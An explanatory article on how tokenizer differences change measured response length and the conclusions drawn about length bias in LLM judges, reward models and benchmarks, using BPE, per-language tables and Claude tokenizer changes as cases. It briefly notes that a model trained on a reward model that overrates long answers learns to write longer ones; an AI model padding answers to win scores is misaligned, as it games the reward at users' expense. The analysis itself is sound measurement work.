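# How the choice of tokenizer changes measured response length and conclusions about length bias

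## Text length, tokenizers and length bias

A language model reads and writes text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. The model's tokenizer splits text into these tokens, and different families of models use different tokenizers. Evaluators measure the length of a model's responses partly because long responses cost more money and take longer to read, and partly because whoever grades the responses may favour long ones. Tokens are the most convenient unit because the software that serves a model usually reports token counts, but the amount of text in a token varies from model to model.

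In a hypothetical example, responses from model A average 2,000 characters and those from model B average 1,800, so A's are 11% longer. Native token counts, which measure each response with the tokenizer of the model that wrote it, average 500 for A and 540 for B on the same responses, so B's are 8% longer. Both counts are correct. The ranking reverses because A's tokenizer averages 4.0 characters per token and B's averages only 3.33.

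The numbers are invented, but tokenizers do differ by this much. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a new tokenizer in April 2026, it warned that the same input could take roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, Willison (2026) counted the tokens in one long text and got 7,335 for Opus 4.7 and 5,039 for Opus 4.6. A chart of response length in native tokens would jump at that release even if the new model wrote the same text as the old one.

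### How byte-pair encoding works

Most language models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a data compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to split words into fragments. Translation systems of the time had fixed lists of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not handle a word outside the list. A system with a vocabulary of fragments can combine them to form words that were not in its training data.

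Training starts by splitting each word of a corpus into characters and adding an end-of-word marker. The program then counts every pair of neighbouring symbols, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever it occurs, and repeats the process. Each merge adds one symbol, so the final vocabulary size is the number of starting symbols plus the number of merges, which the designer chooses.

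Sennrich and colleagues include a short program with a toy corpus: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The corpus has eleven starting symbols, ten letters plus the end-of-word marker. The steps below were worked out by hand, with ties going to the pair the program processes first.

1. The pair e–s occurs nine times and becomes "es". The next two merges extend it to "est" and then to "est" with the end marker.
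2. The pair l–o, with seven occurrences, becomes "lo", and then "lo" and w become "low". After these five merges "newest" takes four tokens (n, e, w, est), and so does "widest" (w, i, d, est).
3. Three more merges turn "newest" into a single token, because it is the commonest word in the corpus. "Widest" still takes four.

To tokenize new text, the program splits it into characters and applies the learned merges. The word "lowest" never occurs in the toy corpus, yet it becomes two tokens, "low" and "est", while "widest", which does occur, becomes four. The number of tokens in a word depends on how frequent its pieces were in training, and the word's length is a poor guide to it.

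### Why the count changes

A tokenizer with more merges has a larger vocabulary with longer tokens, so it splits the same text into fewer of them. In *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation*, Dagan, Synnaeve and Rozière (2024) trained tokenizers with several vocabulary sizes and compared their token counts with those from the tokenizer of Llama, Meta's 2023 model. With GPT-4's splitting rule and a vocabulary of 32,000, English text took 0.97 times as many tokens as with Llama's tokenizer. With a vocabulary of 100,000, it took 0.86 times as many. The gains shrink as the vocabulary grows because the most frequent strings get their tokens first.

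A tokenizer's training corpus determines which strings become tokens. If the corpus contains a lot of code, more of the tokens suit code and fewer suit other text. In tests by Dagan and colleagues, raising the multilingual share of the corpus from 10% to 50% reduced the token count of multilingual text by only about 5%.

Splitting rules can matter much more. Before any merging, the tokenizer cuts the text into chunks, usually with a search pattern that separates words and sets off punctuation. No merge may cross from one chunk into the next, so "the cat" does not normally become one token. When Dagan and colleagues removed the splitting rule, the 100,000-entry tokenizer's figure for English fell from 0.86 to 0.74. But in a comparison at 32,000 entries, their models solved fewer programming problems when the tokenizer had no splitting rule. *How Much is Enough?* (2025) cites earlier work in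 which the splitting step affected the result more than the choice of tokenization algorithm did.

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) show in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* how severe the constraint can be. Since merges stay inside chunks, a text can never take fewer tokens than it has chunks, whatever the vocabulary or corpus. The widely copied rule from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, defines a word as a run of letters. Unicode, the international standard for encoding text, classes Nepali vowel signs as marks, so the rule splits a Nepali word at every vowel sign. The team trained two tokenizers on the same corpus, each with 65,536 entries, one using the GPT-2 definition and the other also allowing marks in words. Nepali took 4.78 tokens per word with the first and 1.58 with the second. When the Nepali share of the corpus rose from 5% to 95%, the first tokenizer's count changed by only 1.7%, compared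 with 33.9% for the second. English went from 1.276 tokens per word with the first to 1.303 with the second, although both definitions split English identically, because whole Nepali words took up vocabulary entries that had gone to English.

A newer tokenizer with a larger vocabulary can give a higher count for the same text. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, a guide to the company's tokenizer library, shows that the string "2 + 2 = 4" takes five tokens with the GPT-3 tokenizer and seven with the GPT-4 and GPT-4o tokenizers, which separate a digit from the space before it.

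### Units of length

A byte is eight bits of stored data. The number of bytes in a text depends on the encoding. UTF-8, the usual encoding, uses one byte for an unaccented English letter and two to four for most other characters. A code point is one entry in Unicode's register of characters. "Character" here always means one code point, and Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) use the same convention in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*. They prefer code points to bytes because byte counts depend on the encoding, and to grapheme clusters (what a reader sees as one written sign) because those counts can vary with the version of Unicode and the software. The three counts are the same in plain English text but can differ in other text. The Nepali word *nepālī*, in its own script, has three written signs, six code points and 18 bytes.

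Words are harder to define. Splitting at spaces works for English but not for Thai, Chinese or Japanese, which do not put spaces between words. Regmi and colleagues give no per-word figure for such scripts. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a comparison of models across languages, treats each non-blank Chinese character as a word. Readers therefore need to know how words were counted to interpret a "tokens per word" figure for Chinese.

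Tokens are the pieces into which a particular tokenizer splits text. As Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) point out in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, the byte count is a property of the text, while the token count depends on the tokenizer. In an example from OpenAI, a Japanese birthday greeting of nine characters (27 bytes) becomes 14 tokens with GPT-3's tokenizer, nine with GPT-4's and eight with GPT-4o's. GPT-3's count can exceed the number of characters because a token may hold only some of a character's bytes. A token count is therefore an incomplete measurement unless the tokenizer is named. One way to complete the measurement is to count every response with the same reference tokenizer, whichever model wrote it.

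Reported token counts may also include more than the text. Chat software wraps each message in formatting, which OpenAI's example code counts as about three tokens per message. Some tokenizers are not public, including Claude Opus 4.8's, so *Language Equality has a Price* had to take its counts for that model from Anthropic's counting service and subtract the constant overhead.

Two ratios connect these units. If a text has *C* characters and *W* words, and a given tokenizer cuts it into *N* tokens, then

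- characters per token: *r* = *C* / *N*
- fertility (tokens per word): *f* = *N* / *W*

A tokenizer produces few tokens for a text when *r* is high and many when *f* is high. Their product, *r* × *f* = *C* / *W*, is the number of characters per word, including spaces and punctuation. It does not depend on the tokenizer, so for a fixed text either ratio can be calculated from the other.

There are two ways to average characters per token over a collection of texts, and they can give different results. Suppose one 100-character text takes 20 tokens and another takes 50. Dividing total characters by total tokens gives 200/70, or about 2.86. Averaging the two texts' ratios, 5.0 and 2.0, gives 3.5. Only the first average, multiplied by the total number of tokens, gives the correct total number of characters.

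*Beyond Fertility* (2025) argues that both ratios hide whether a tokenizer keeps common words whole. This is a fair objection to using them to grade tokenizers, but it matters less for measuring length, where the goal is a total.

### One sentence in every unit

Roberts and colleagues count the tokens in "A fox knows many things, but a hedgehog knows one big thing." under several tokenizers. The sentence has 60 characters, 60 bytes and 12 words. The token counts below are theirs, and the two ratios are calculated from these figures.

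| Tokenizer | Tokens | Characters per token | Fertility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3; GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 15 | 4.00 | 1.25 |
| Llama 4; Mistral's Tekken; GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 16 | 3.75 | 1.33 |
| Llama 1 and 2; Mistral's earlier tokenizer | 18 | 3.33 | 1.50 |

A common rule of thumb is that one token equals about four characters or three quarters of a word. The first row matches the character figure exactly, the second matches the word figure, and the last matches neither. Llama's token count fell from 18 to 15 and then rose to 16 over successive generations, so even comparisons within one model family can mislead.

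The range is narrow because the sentence is easy to tokenize. A splitting rule that keeps each word with the space before it and separates punctuation divides the sentence into 14 chunks, so no tokenizer with such a rule can produce fewer than 14 tokens. Most tokenizers come close to 14 because the words are common. Token counts can differ more for text with rarer words, numbers or other scripts.

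### Win rates, judges and reward models

Length becomes a problem in pairwise evaluation, where two models answer the same prompt and a judge, human or machine, picks the better answer or declares a tie. The method suits requests that have no answer key, such as a letter of apology or a travel plan.

A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it wins, with a tie usually counting as half a win. For example, a model that wins 110 of 200 prompts, ties 10 and loses 80 would have a win rate of (110 + 5) / 200, or 57.5%. The win rate may change with a different opponent, set of prompts or judge.

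An LLM judge is a language model that grades responses. The evaluator gives it the request, one or two responses and instructions about what to reward, and it returns a score or a choice. This is much cheaper than paying people. Evaluators often run each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, because the verdict can depend on which response comes first. The judge reads both responses through its own tokenizer, so its token counts may differ from those of the models that wrote them.

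A reward model gives a response a numerical score. Developers train it on preference data, which are records of which of two responses a person or an LLM judge chose. In the usual set-up the model gives scores *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> to the two responses, and the predicted probability that A is the preferred one is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

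Training adjusts the reward model so that the responses people chose score higher. Developers can then use the scores to train a language model, which learns to write responses that score well. If the reward model overrates long answers, the language model will tend to write longer ones.

Length bias is a judge's or reward model's preference for longer (or shorter) responses beyond what their quality warrants. It is difficult to decide how much of a preference quality warrants. Suppose someone asks why bread dough rises, and a two-sentence answer explains that yeast gives off gas, which the dough traps. A second answer adds that old yeast may be dead and describes how to test it in warm water. A third gives the original two sentences and then repeats them in different words. A judge may well be right to prefer the second answer to the first, but a judge that prefers the third to the first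 is rewarding length itself. Many real answers fall between these cases because they add accurate material that nobody asked for. Whether preferring them counts as length bias depends on what the evaluator means by quality.

A simple model makes the distinction explicit. Let Δ*Q* be the difference in quality between responses A and B, and Δ*L* the difference in length, and suppose that the judge's chance of choosing A rises with

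*α*Δ*Q* + *β*Δ*L*.

An unbiased judge has *β* = 0, but it may still choose the longer response most of the time, because longer responses often contain more useful content and Δ*Q* and Δ*L* therefore rise together. The longer response's win rate is thus little evidence of *β*, and tests for length bias have to separate the quality term from the length term.

Δ*L* also needs a unit. Suppose a model with Llama 2's tokenizer and a model with Llama 3's both answer a prompt with the fox sentence. Counted with each model's own tokenizer, the first response is 20% longer (18 tokens against 15), although the judge is comparing identical texts.

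## How much token counts differ for the same text

The fox sentence takes between 15 and 18 tokens, a difference of up to 20%, but it is one short sentence of common words. Roberts and colleagues also ran ten tokenizers over large samples of text. The tokenizers are those used by Claude 3 to 4.5, DeepSeek V3 and R1, Gemini 2 and 2.5, Grok 3 and 4, OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-5, Llama 4, Qwen, Jamba, Reka Flash and the Mistral models that use Tekken.

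### Ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text

The samples came from eight sources: Paul Graham's essays about technology, scientific papers from October 2025, Python code, the HTML of ten popular websites, financial tables, pairs of UUIDs (long identifiers of random digits and letters), the first 100,000 digits of π, and a list of about 5,000 emoji. The team drew 50 samples of at least 1,000 characters from each source, cutting only at spaces or line breaks, and averaged the characters per token for each tokenizer.

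For six of the eight kinds of text, the least efficient tokenizer produced about 20 to 50% more tokens on average than the most efficient one. For digits and emoji, it produced about twice as many. Counts for digits vary so much partly because some splitting rules allow several digits in a token and others allow only one. These figures compare the two extremes out of ten tokenizers, and most pairs will be closer together. Even so, a 20% gap is larger than many of the length differences that evaluators report between models.

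The kind of text affected token counts more than the tokenizer did. For most of the models, characters per token varied by nearly a factor of ten, from emoji at the low end to code or essays at the high end. Among ordinary prose, essays had about 25% more characters per token than scientific papers. So if a model writes a casual answer and a technical one with the same number of characters, the technical one will take about a quarter more tokens with the same tokenizer.

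Errors in a text also raise its token count. Roberts and colleagues took one essay and randomly replaced more and more of its characters, keeping its length in characters the same. Characters per token fell exponentially as the share of replaced characters grew, because a misspelled word rarely matches a long entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary.

The percentages come from a small corpus in which one essayist and one code repository each represent a whole category. Another author or programming language would give somewhat different numbers. The broad pattern is more likely to hold, because it follows from how tokenizers are trained.

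### The rule of 0.75 words per token

Roberts and colleagues tested the common rule that a token equals about three quarters of a word. They ranked the 10,000 most frequent English words in a Google corpus by frequency and calculated a moving average of words per token along the list.

For Claude and Gemini, the average stayed well above 0.75 words per token over the first 5,000 words and approached 0.75 only near the 10,000th, so the rule overestimates their token counts when the words are common. For DeepSeek and Mistral, the average over the 10,000 words was closer to 0.6, so the rule underestimates their token counts. At 0.6, a list of 750 words takes 1,250 tokens, not the 1,000 expected under the rule.

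The team then drew 10,000 words at random from WordNet, a large dictionary database in which most entries are rare, and the average fell to between 0.35 and 0.45 words per token. For example, "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four tokens with the tokenizer of Fuyu, a model from Adept, and nine with that of Llama 1 and 2.

The test's word list gives every word equal weight, but in real prose "the" occurs far more often than the ten-thousandth word, which raises the number of words per token. Punctuation lowers it by adding tokens without adding words. The test is good evidence that the ratio depends on the tokenizer and the text's vocabulary, but 0.6 is no better than 0.75 as a general rule.

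### Context limits in one unit

A model's context limit is the most tokens it can process at once, including both input and output. Developers count these tokens with the model's own tokenizer, so two models with the same stated limit can hold different amounts of text. Roberts and colleagues converted the limits into a common unit.

1. They multiplied the stated limit by the characters per token that the model's tokenizer averaged on a given kind of text. This gives a limit in characters for that kind of text.
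2. They divided the result by the characters per token of Llama 3's tokenizer on essays. This gives the limit in "equivalent Llama 3 essay tokens".

As a formula, with *L* for the stated limit,

equivalent limit = *L* × *r*<sub>model, text</sub> / *r*<sub>Llama 3, essays</sub>.

In a hypothetical example, a model has a stated limit of 200,000 tokens and its tokenizer averages 3.0 characters per token on financial tables, so it can hold 600,000 characters of tables. If Llama 3's tokenizer averages 4.5 characters per token on essays, the equivalent limit for 600,000 characters of essays is about 133,000 Llama 3 tokens.

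For almost every kind of text, the equivalent limit was far below the stated one, and models with the same stated limit had different equivalent limits. The first result depends heavily on the choice of unit. Essays are among the easiest texts to compress, so the equivalent limit for most other kinds would be below the stated one even for a model that used Llama 3's own tokenizer. The paper acknowledges that the choice of reference is arbitrary. That choice does not affect the ratios between models' limits on the same kind of text, because every limit is divided by the same number.

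### Differences between languages

Comparing tokenizers only on English text misses much of the difference between them. *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) compared the tokenizers of 24 models, several of which share a tokenizer, on Wikipedia articles in 15 languages, using 100 articles and about 50,000 characters for each language.

In English, the averages ranged from 4.27 characters per token for Llama 2 to 5.18 for Gemma 2, a difference of 21%. The lowest averages all came from tokenizers with fewer than 100,000 vocabulary entries, although GPT-2's tokenizer, with about 50,000, averaged 5.05. Tokenizers with at least 100,000 entries averaged between 4.97 and 5.18, a difference of only 4%. This range is much narrower than the one Roberts and colleagues found, perhaps because Chiu tested only models with public tokenizers and used only encyclopedia articles.

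The table gives characters per token for seven of the tokenizers in Chiu's comparison. BLOOM is a multilingual model from 2022, and Phi-4 is a Microsoft model.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | English | French | Russian | Hindi | Thai | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Llama 2 | 32,000 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 | 100,352 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
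| Llama 3.1 | 128,256 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 151,665 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| BLOOM | 250,680 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 256,000 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

Each column compares tokenizers on identical text. Values within a row are harder to compare, because the articles are not translations of each other and a Chinese character usually carries more meaning than a Latin letter. A value below 1 means the average character takes more than one token, which happens when the vocabulary has few entries for a script.

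The Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 rows agree in English and French, but Phi-4's tokenizer needs about 1.5 times as many tokens as Llama 3.1's in Russian and Chinese and nearly twice as many in Hindi. BLOOM's tokenizer has a vocabulary almost twice as large as Llama 3.1's, yet it needs about half as many tokens in Hindi and more than twice as many in Thai. Vocabulary size predicts these counts poorly because the languages the entries serve matter more.

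Roberts and colleagues tested whether a language's share of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many developers use for training, predicts these differences. They translated essays into other languages, measured characters per token in each, and found no significant correlation with that share.

The fertility figures in *TokLens*, which measure average tokens per word, also need careful interpretation. Multiplying fertility by characters per token should give the same number of characters per word for every tokenizer, but the published English figures give 6.5 for Llama 2 (4.27 × 1.52) and 8.2 for GPT-2 (5.05 × 1.63). The likely reason is that Chiu calculates fertility by tokenizing each word separately, while characters per token come from whole passages. Many tokenizers store a common word together with the space before it, so the same word without the space may need extra tokens.

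Assuming about 6.5 characters per word in the English sample, Llama 3.1's tokenizer averages roughly 0.79 words per token in running text and Llama 2's averages roughly 0.66. The rule of 0.75 words per token falls between these two estimates.

The other measure, "parity", is meant to be a language's tokens per character relative to English. GPT-2's tokenizer averages 5.05 characters per token in English and about 1.0 in Russian, which implies a parity near 5 for Russian, but the published value is 14.9. The published values appear to be ratios of raw token totals from samples of unequal length. That error would cancel when comparing two tokenizers on the same language, but it makes the ratios unreliable for comparing languages.

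### Differences between documents

Averages for a language or a kind of text can still be far off for a single document. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, measured how much the earlier parts of a long document help a model predict the later parts. Because the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5 models they used have different tokenizers, they stated distances in bytes and had to work out how bytes corresponded to tokens.

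Their main texts were 500 scanned books, mostly from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and 500 scientific documents converted from PDF. In a sample of 16 documents from each set, bytes per token ranged from about 2.4 to 5.5. A 4,096-byte passage took about 1,000 tokens in one book and 1,600 in another. Lufkin and colleagues attribute low bytes per token to numerals, rare words and scanning errors, which agrees with Roberts and colleagues' experiment on damaged text. Within a document, bytes per token stayed nearly constant.

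The two tokenizers differed much less. They averaged 3.77 and 3.85 bytes per token on the sampled books, a 2% gap, and 4.18 and 4.37 on the sampled scientific documents, a 5% gap. Over all 500 documents in each set, the medians were 4.07 and 4.21 for books and 4.24 and 4.46 for scientific documents.

These are averages over collections, so the two tokenizers may differ more on individual documents. Both also have large vocabularies, and an older tokenizer might differ more from either. For this pair, though, an estimate of a document's character count from its token count will usually be further off if it uses the average rate for books than if it uses the wrong tokenizer's average.

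### The tokenizer change in Claude Opus 4.7

Users who send the same text to a newer model can get a different token count even when they stay with the same company. Anthropic changed its tokenizer between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Its counting service returns a token count for any text with either model, so anyone can measure the effect of the tokenizer alone by counting the same text with both.

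Anthropic gave a range of roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens and said the increase depends on the type of content. The long text Willison counted was the system prompt of Opus 4.7, the standing instructions Anthropic gives the model in its chat product. The ratio of his two counts is 1.46, above the top of Anthropic's range. The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* (2026) reports tests by a developer, Abhishek Ray, who compared several kinds of text, some from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

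| Text | Opus 4.7 tokens for each Opus 4.6 token | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | 1.47 | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.7 system prompt | 1.46 | Willison |
| A file of project instructions for Claude Code | 1.445 | The Decoder |
| Real Claude Code content, average | 1.325 | The Decoder |
| 30-page PDF | 1.08 | Willison |
| Chinese and Japanese text | barely above 1 | The Decoder |

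Ray also found that token counts rose more for code than for ordinary prose. The PDF figure may reflect images as well as text, because a model can receive the pages of a PDF in both forms. Anthropic has not published either tokenizer, so outsiders can measure the differences between languages but cannot trace them to particular vocabulary entries or splitting rules.

Data from real use point to similar increases. The Decoder cites a community collection of 483 submissions, which averaged 37.4% more tokens per request. *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* uses traffic from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. OpenRouter counts each request both in the model's native tokens and with OpenRouter's own tokenizer, and it compared the ratio of native tokens to its own count before and after the change. For prompts of more than 128,000 tokens, the ratio rose from about 1.30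 with Opus 4.6 to 1.73 with Opus 4.7, an increase of 33%. The increase was 32 to 34% for prompts above 10,000 tokens and 42 to 45% for shorter ones, and responses showed the same inflation.

OpenRouter notes that this comparison does not use identical text. Using its own tokenizer removes most of the effect of differences in prompt length, but not the effect of differences in content. For example, the ratio would also change if people moved their programming work to Opus 4.7 but kept their Japanese correspondence on Opus 4.6.

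Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 also generates more reasoning at higher effort settings, particularly late in long tasks. If a user's output tokens rose by 50% after switching to Opus 4.7, the total alone would not show how much of the increase came from the tokenizer and how much from extra text.

### Which later models share the new tokenizer

Claude models before Opus 4.7 appear to share a tokenizer. Roberts and colleagues treat Claude 3 to 4.5 as a single case, and Willison concluded that Opus 4.7 was the first to change tokenizers, so Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 would use the older one.

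The evidence for later models is less direct. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking computing costs, relays Anthropic's note that models from Claude 4.7 onward use a newer tokenizer that produces roughly 30% more tokens for the same text. Taken literally, that includes Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and the Fable models. Synthorai, which sells access to these models, separately checked part of this in *Claude Fable 5*. It found that Fable 5 tokenized text identically to Opus 4.8 and produced about 45% more tokens than Opus 4.6 on English text.

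There is only indirect evidence about the newest Opus model's tokenizer. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists breaking changes and differences in behaviour from Opus 5 but does not mention the tokenizer, which suggests that it is unchanged.

Sonnet 5, released on June 30, 2026, also brought a new tokenizer, according to mcp.directory's *Claude Sonnet 5, Explained*, though "new" may only mean new to the Sonnet line. This fits the note that CloudZero relays, but it does not prove that Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.7 share a tokenizer. If the counting service returns the same counts for both models on long passages of English, code and Japanese, they very probably do. A match on one short English sentence would be weak evidence, since the fox sentence takes 16 tokens with three different companies' tokenizers.

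### Why no fixed factor converts one count to another

It would be convenient to multiply every Opus 4.6 count by 1.35, or every Phi-4 count by some other number, and then compare the results. The definition of characters per token shows what this would require. If tokenizers A and B cut the same text into *N*<sub>A</sub> and *N*<sub>B</sub> tokens, then

*N*<sub>B</sub> / *N*<sub>A</sub> = *r*<sub>A</sub> / *r*<sub>B</sub>.

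A fixed conversion factor exists only if *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> vary in proportion from text to text. The measurements show that they do not. The factor from Llama 3.1 to Phi-4 is about 1.0 in English and 1.9 in Hindi. The factor from Llama 3.1 to BLOOM is 1.03 in English, about 0.5 in Hindi and 2.2 in Thai, so even which tokenizer produces more tokens depends on the language. The factor from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 ranges from almost 1 for Japanese to 1.47 for technical documentation.

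An average factor can still be correct for a particular collection. If a share *p*<sub>k</sub> of A's tokens comes from texts of type *k*, and that type has the factor *m*<sub>k</sub>, then the factor for the whole collection is the weighted sum

*m* = Σ *p*<sub>k</sub> *m*<sub>k</sub>.

The overall factor for converting Opus 4.6 token counts to Opus 4.7 counts depends on the mix of text as well as on the tokenizers. In a constructed example, 70% of a company's Opus 4.6 tokens come from English documentation, with a factor of 1.47, and 30% come from Japanese text, with a factor of 1.0. The overall factor is 0.7 × 1.47 + 0.3 × 1.0, or about 1.33. If the company expands in Japan and the shares become 40% English and 60% Japanese, the factor falls to about 1.19. The old factor would then overstate the number of Opus 4.7 tokens by about 12%.

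An error of that size may be tolerable in a budget, and a factor measured on last month's traffic is probably good enough to estimate next month's bill. The factor is less suitable for individual responses. In the same example, a factor of 1.33 gives nearly 10% too few tokens for a page of English documentation and 33% too many for a page of Japanese. Anyone who has kept the text can count it again with the other tokenizer instead of estimating.

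## Comparing response lengths across models

If an evaluator compares five developers' models by their native token counts, the response lengths may be in five different units. Counting all the responses with one reference tokenizer puts them in the same unit, but the evaluator needs their full text and has to choose the tokenizer.

### Native and reference counts in practice

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks language models, has used both kinds of count. Its *Benchmarking Methodology* distinguishes "native tokens", to which prices generally refer, from "OpenAI tokens", a standard unit for comparing models fairly. The definition of OpenAI tokens is slightly inconsistent, because it names the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but adds that the company generally counts with o200k_base, the GPT-4o tokenizer, which can give a different count.

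The choice of unit affects measurements of speed as well as length. Suppose two models each produce 450 characters of similar English text per second, and their tokenizers average 4.5 and 3.6 characters per token. The first model's speed is 100 tokens per second and the second's is 125 when each is counted with its own tokenizer. If both outputs are counted in OpenAI tokens, the speeds are about equal, which matches what a user would see as the text appears.

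Artificial Analysis measured speed in OpenAI tokens until November 3, 2026, when it switched to the token counts that each provider reports. Its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* explains that these counts include reasoning tokens, which a model generates while working towards an answer, whether or not the provider returns their text. A reference tokenizer cannot count text that the evaluator never receives, so the switch adds hidden reasoning to the measurement, but it also reintroduces differences between tokenizers. The company changed its test workloads and its definition of speed on the same day, so older and newer speed figures would not be comparable even if the token counting had stayed the same.

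Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index combines several tests into one score. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company uses providers' token counts where available, to report costs accurately, and a standard tokenizer in the rare cases where a provider gives none. A chart of the output tokens that different models used on the Index is therefore almost entirely in native tokens.

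### When the order reverses

Since *r* is the number of characters per token, the token count for responses with *C* characters is

*T* = *C* / *r*.

For two models A and B, dividing one count by the other gives

*T*<sub>A</sub> / *T*<sub>B</sub> = (*C*<sub>A</sub> / *C*<sub>B</sub>) × (*r*<sub>B</sub> / *r*<sub>A</sub>).

Suppose A writes more characters, so *C*<sub>A</sub> / *C*<sub>B</sub> is above 1. A has the lower token count if the right-hand side is below 1, which happens when *C*<sub>A</sub> / *C*<sub>B</sub> is smaller than *r*<sub>A</sub> / *r*<sub>B</sub>. The order therefore reverses when

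1 < *C*<sub>A</sub> / *C*<sub>B</sub> < *r*<sub>A</sub> / *r*<sub>B</sub>.

In a constructed case, A's responses average 2,000 characters at 4.5 characters per token, and B's average 1,800 characters at 3.6.

| | Characters | Characters per token | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2,000 | 4.5 | 444 |
| Model B | 1,800 | 3.6 | 500 |

A's responses are 11% longer than B's in characters, but B's are 12.5% longer than A's in tokens. The rankings differ because A averages 4.5 characters per token and B averages 3.6, so A's tokens are 25% longer, which more than offsets its 11% lead in characters. If B's responses stayed the same and A's averaged 2,250 characters, both models would average 500 tokens. Above that length, A's responses would be longer in both units.

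The size of the length difference that can reverse varies widely between pairs of tokenizers. On English encyclopedia articles, only differences of up to about 4% could reverse between the tokenizers Chiu tested that have at least 100,000 entries. In Hindi, a model with Llama 3.1's tokenizer could write almost 90% more text than one with Phi-4's and still have the lower token count.

An evaluator who has only token counts can use the same condition to check whether the model that used more tokens also wrote more characters. When B used *t* times as many tokens as A, it also wrote more characters as long as *r*<sub>A</sub> / *r*<sub>B</sub> is less than *t*. A rough upper limit on that ratio is enough, provided the limit is below *t*.

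For example, *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports how many output tokens three models used on the Intelligence Index: 48 million for Claude Opus 4.5, 81 million for GPT-5.1 and 92 million for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.1 used 69% more tokens than Opus 4.5, and Gemini 3 Pro used 92% more. For Opus 4.5 to have written as much text as GPT-5.1, its tokens would have to hold 69% more characters on average. Roberts and colleagues tested ten tokenizers, including some from all three developers, and the extremes were only 20 to 50% apart on six of the eight kinds of text. Opus 4.5 therefore very probably wrote the least text too.

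Smaller differences in token counts need more care because the tokenizer could account for them. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was more token efficient than almost every other model near the top of the Index. Recent Claude models use a tokenizer that produces about 30% more tokens for the same text than the older Claude tokenizer, so part of any lead Astra has over them may come from the tokenizer. Astra could therefore use fewer tokens than those models without writing less text.

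The values of *r* in these formulas are calculated from the responses, so they depend on what each model writes as well as on its tokenizer. Using a reference tokenizer removes only the difference caused by the tokenizers, so a technical answer will still usually take more tokens than a casual one with the same number of characters.

### Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (June 2026) reports that the new model at its highest effort setting used about 40% more output tokens per Intelligence Index task than Sonnet 4.6. A change of tokenizer can contribute to such an increase, so the token counts alone don't show that Sonnet 5 writes much more text.

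Anthropic confirms in its documentation that Sonnet 5 has a new tokenizer and that the same input text produces approximately 30% more tokens than on Sonnet 4.6, depending on the content. If that figure also holds for the models' output, the amount of text per task rose by a factor of

1.40 / 1.30 = 1.08.

On this estimate the text grew by about 8%, and the tokenizer accounts for most of the reported increase.

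The estimate depends heavily on the 30% figure. In *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, Willison (2026) used both tokenizers to count the tokens in three translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and a Python file. The last column below, calculated from his counts, gives the change in the amount of text that a 40% rise in tokens would imply if all the output resembled the document in that row.

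| Document | Sonnet 4.6 tokens | Sonnet 5 tokens | Ratio | Implied change in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration in English | 2,356 | 3,341 | 1.42 | −1% |
| Declaration in Spanish | 3,572 | 4,747 | 1.33 | +5% |
| Python file, 4,279 lines | 44,014 | 56,113 | 1.27 | +10% |
| Declaration in Chinese | 3,334 | 3,360 | 1.01 | +39% |

The Intelligence Index is mainly in English and includes a good deal of programming, so the relevant rows are English and Python, which imply a change in text length between −1% and +10%. The reported 40% increase is rounded, and if the true figure was anywhere from 35% to 45%, the range widens to between −5% and +14%. An 8% increase in text length is a reasonable central estimate, but the evidence does not rule out that Sonnet 5 wrote slightly less text than its predecessor.

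Willison's counts also indicate that Sonnet 5 very probably has the tokenizer that Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.7. Sonnet 5's count is five or six tokens below Opus 4.7's on all four documents, which range from about 3,300 to 56,000 tokens. A difference caused by vocabulary or splitting rules would grow with the length of the text, so this nearly constant difference probably comes from the formatting around the message.

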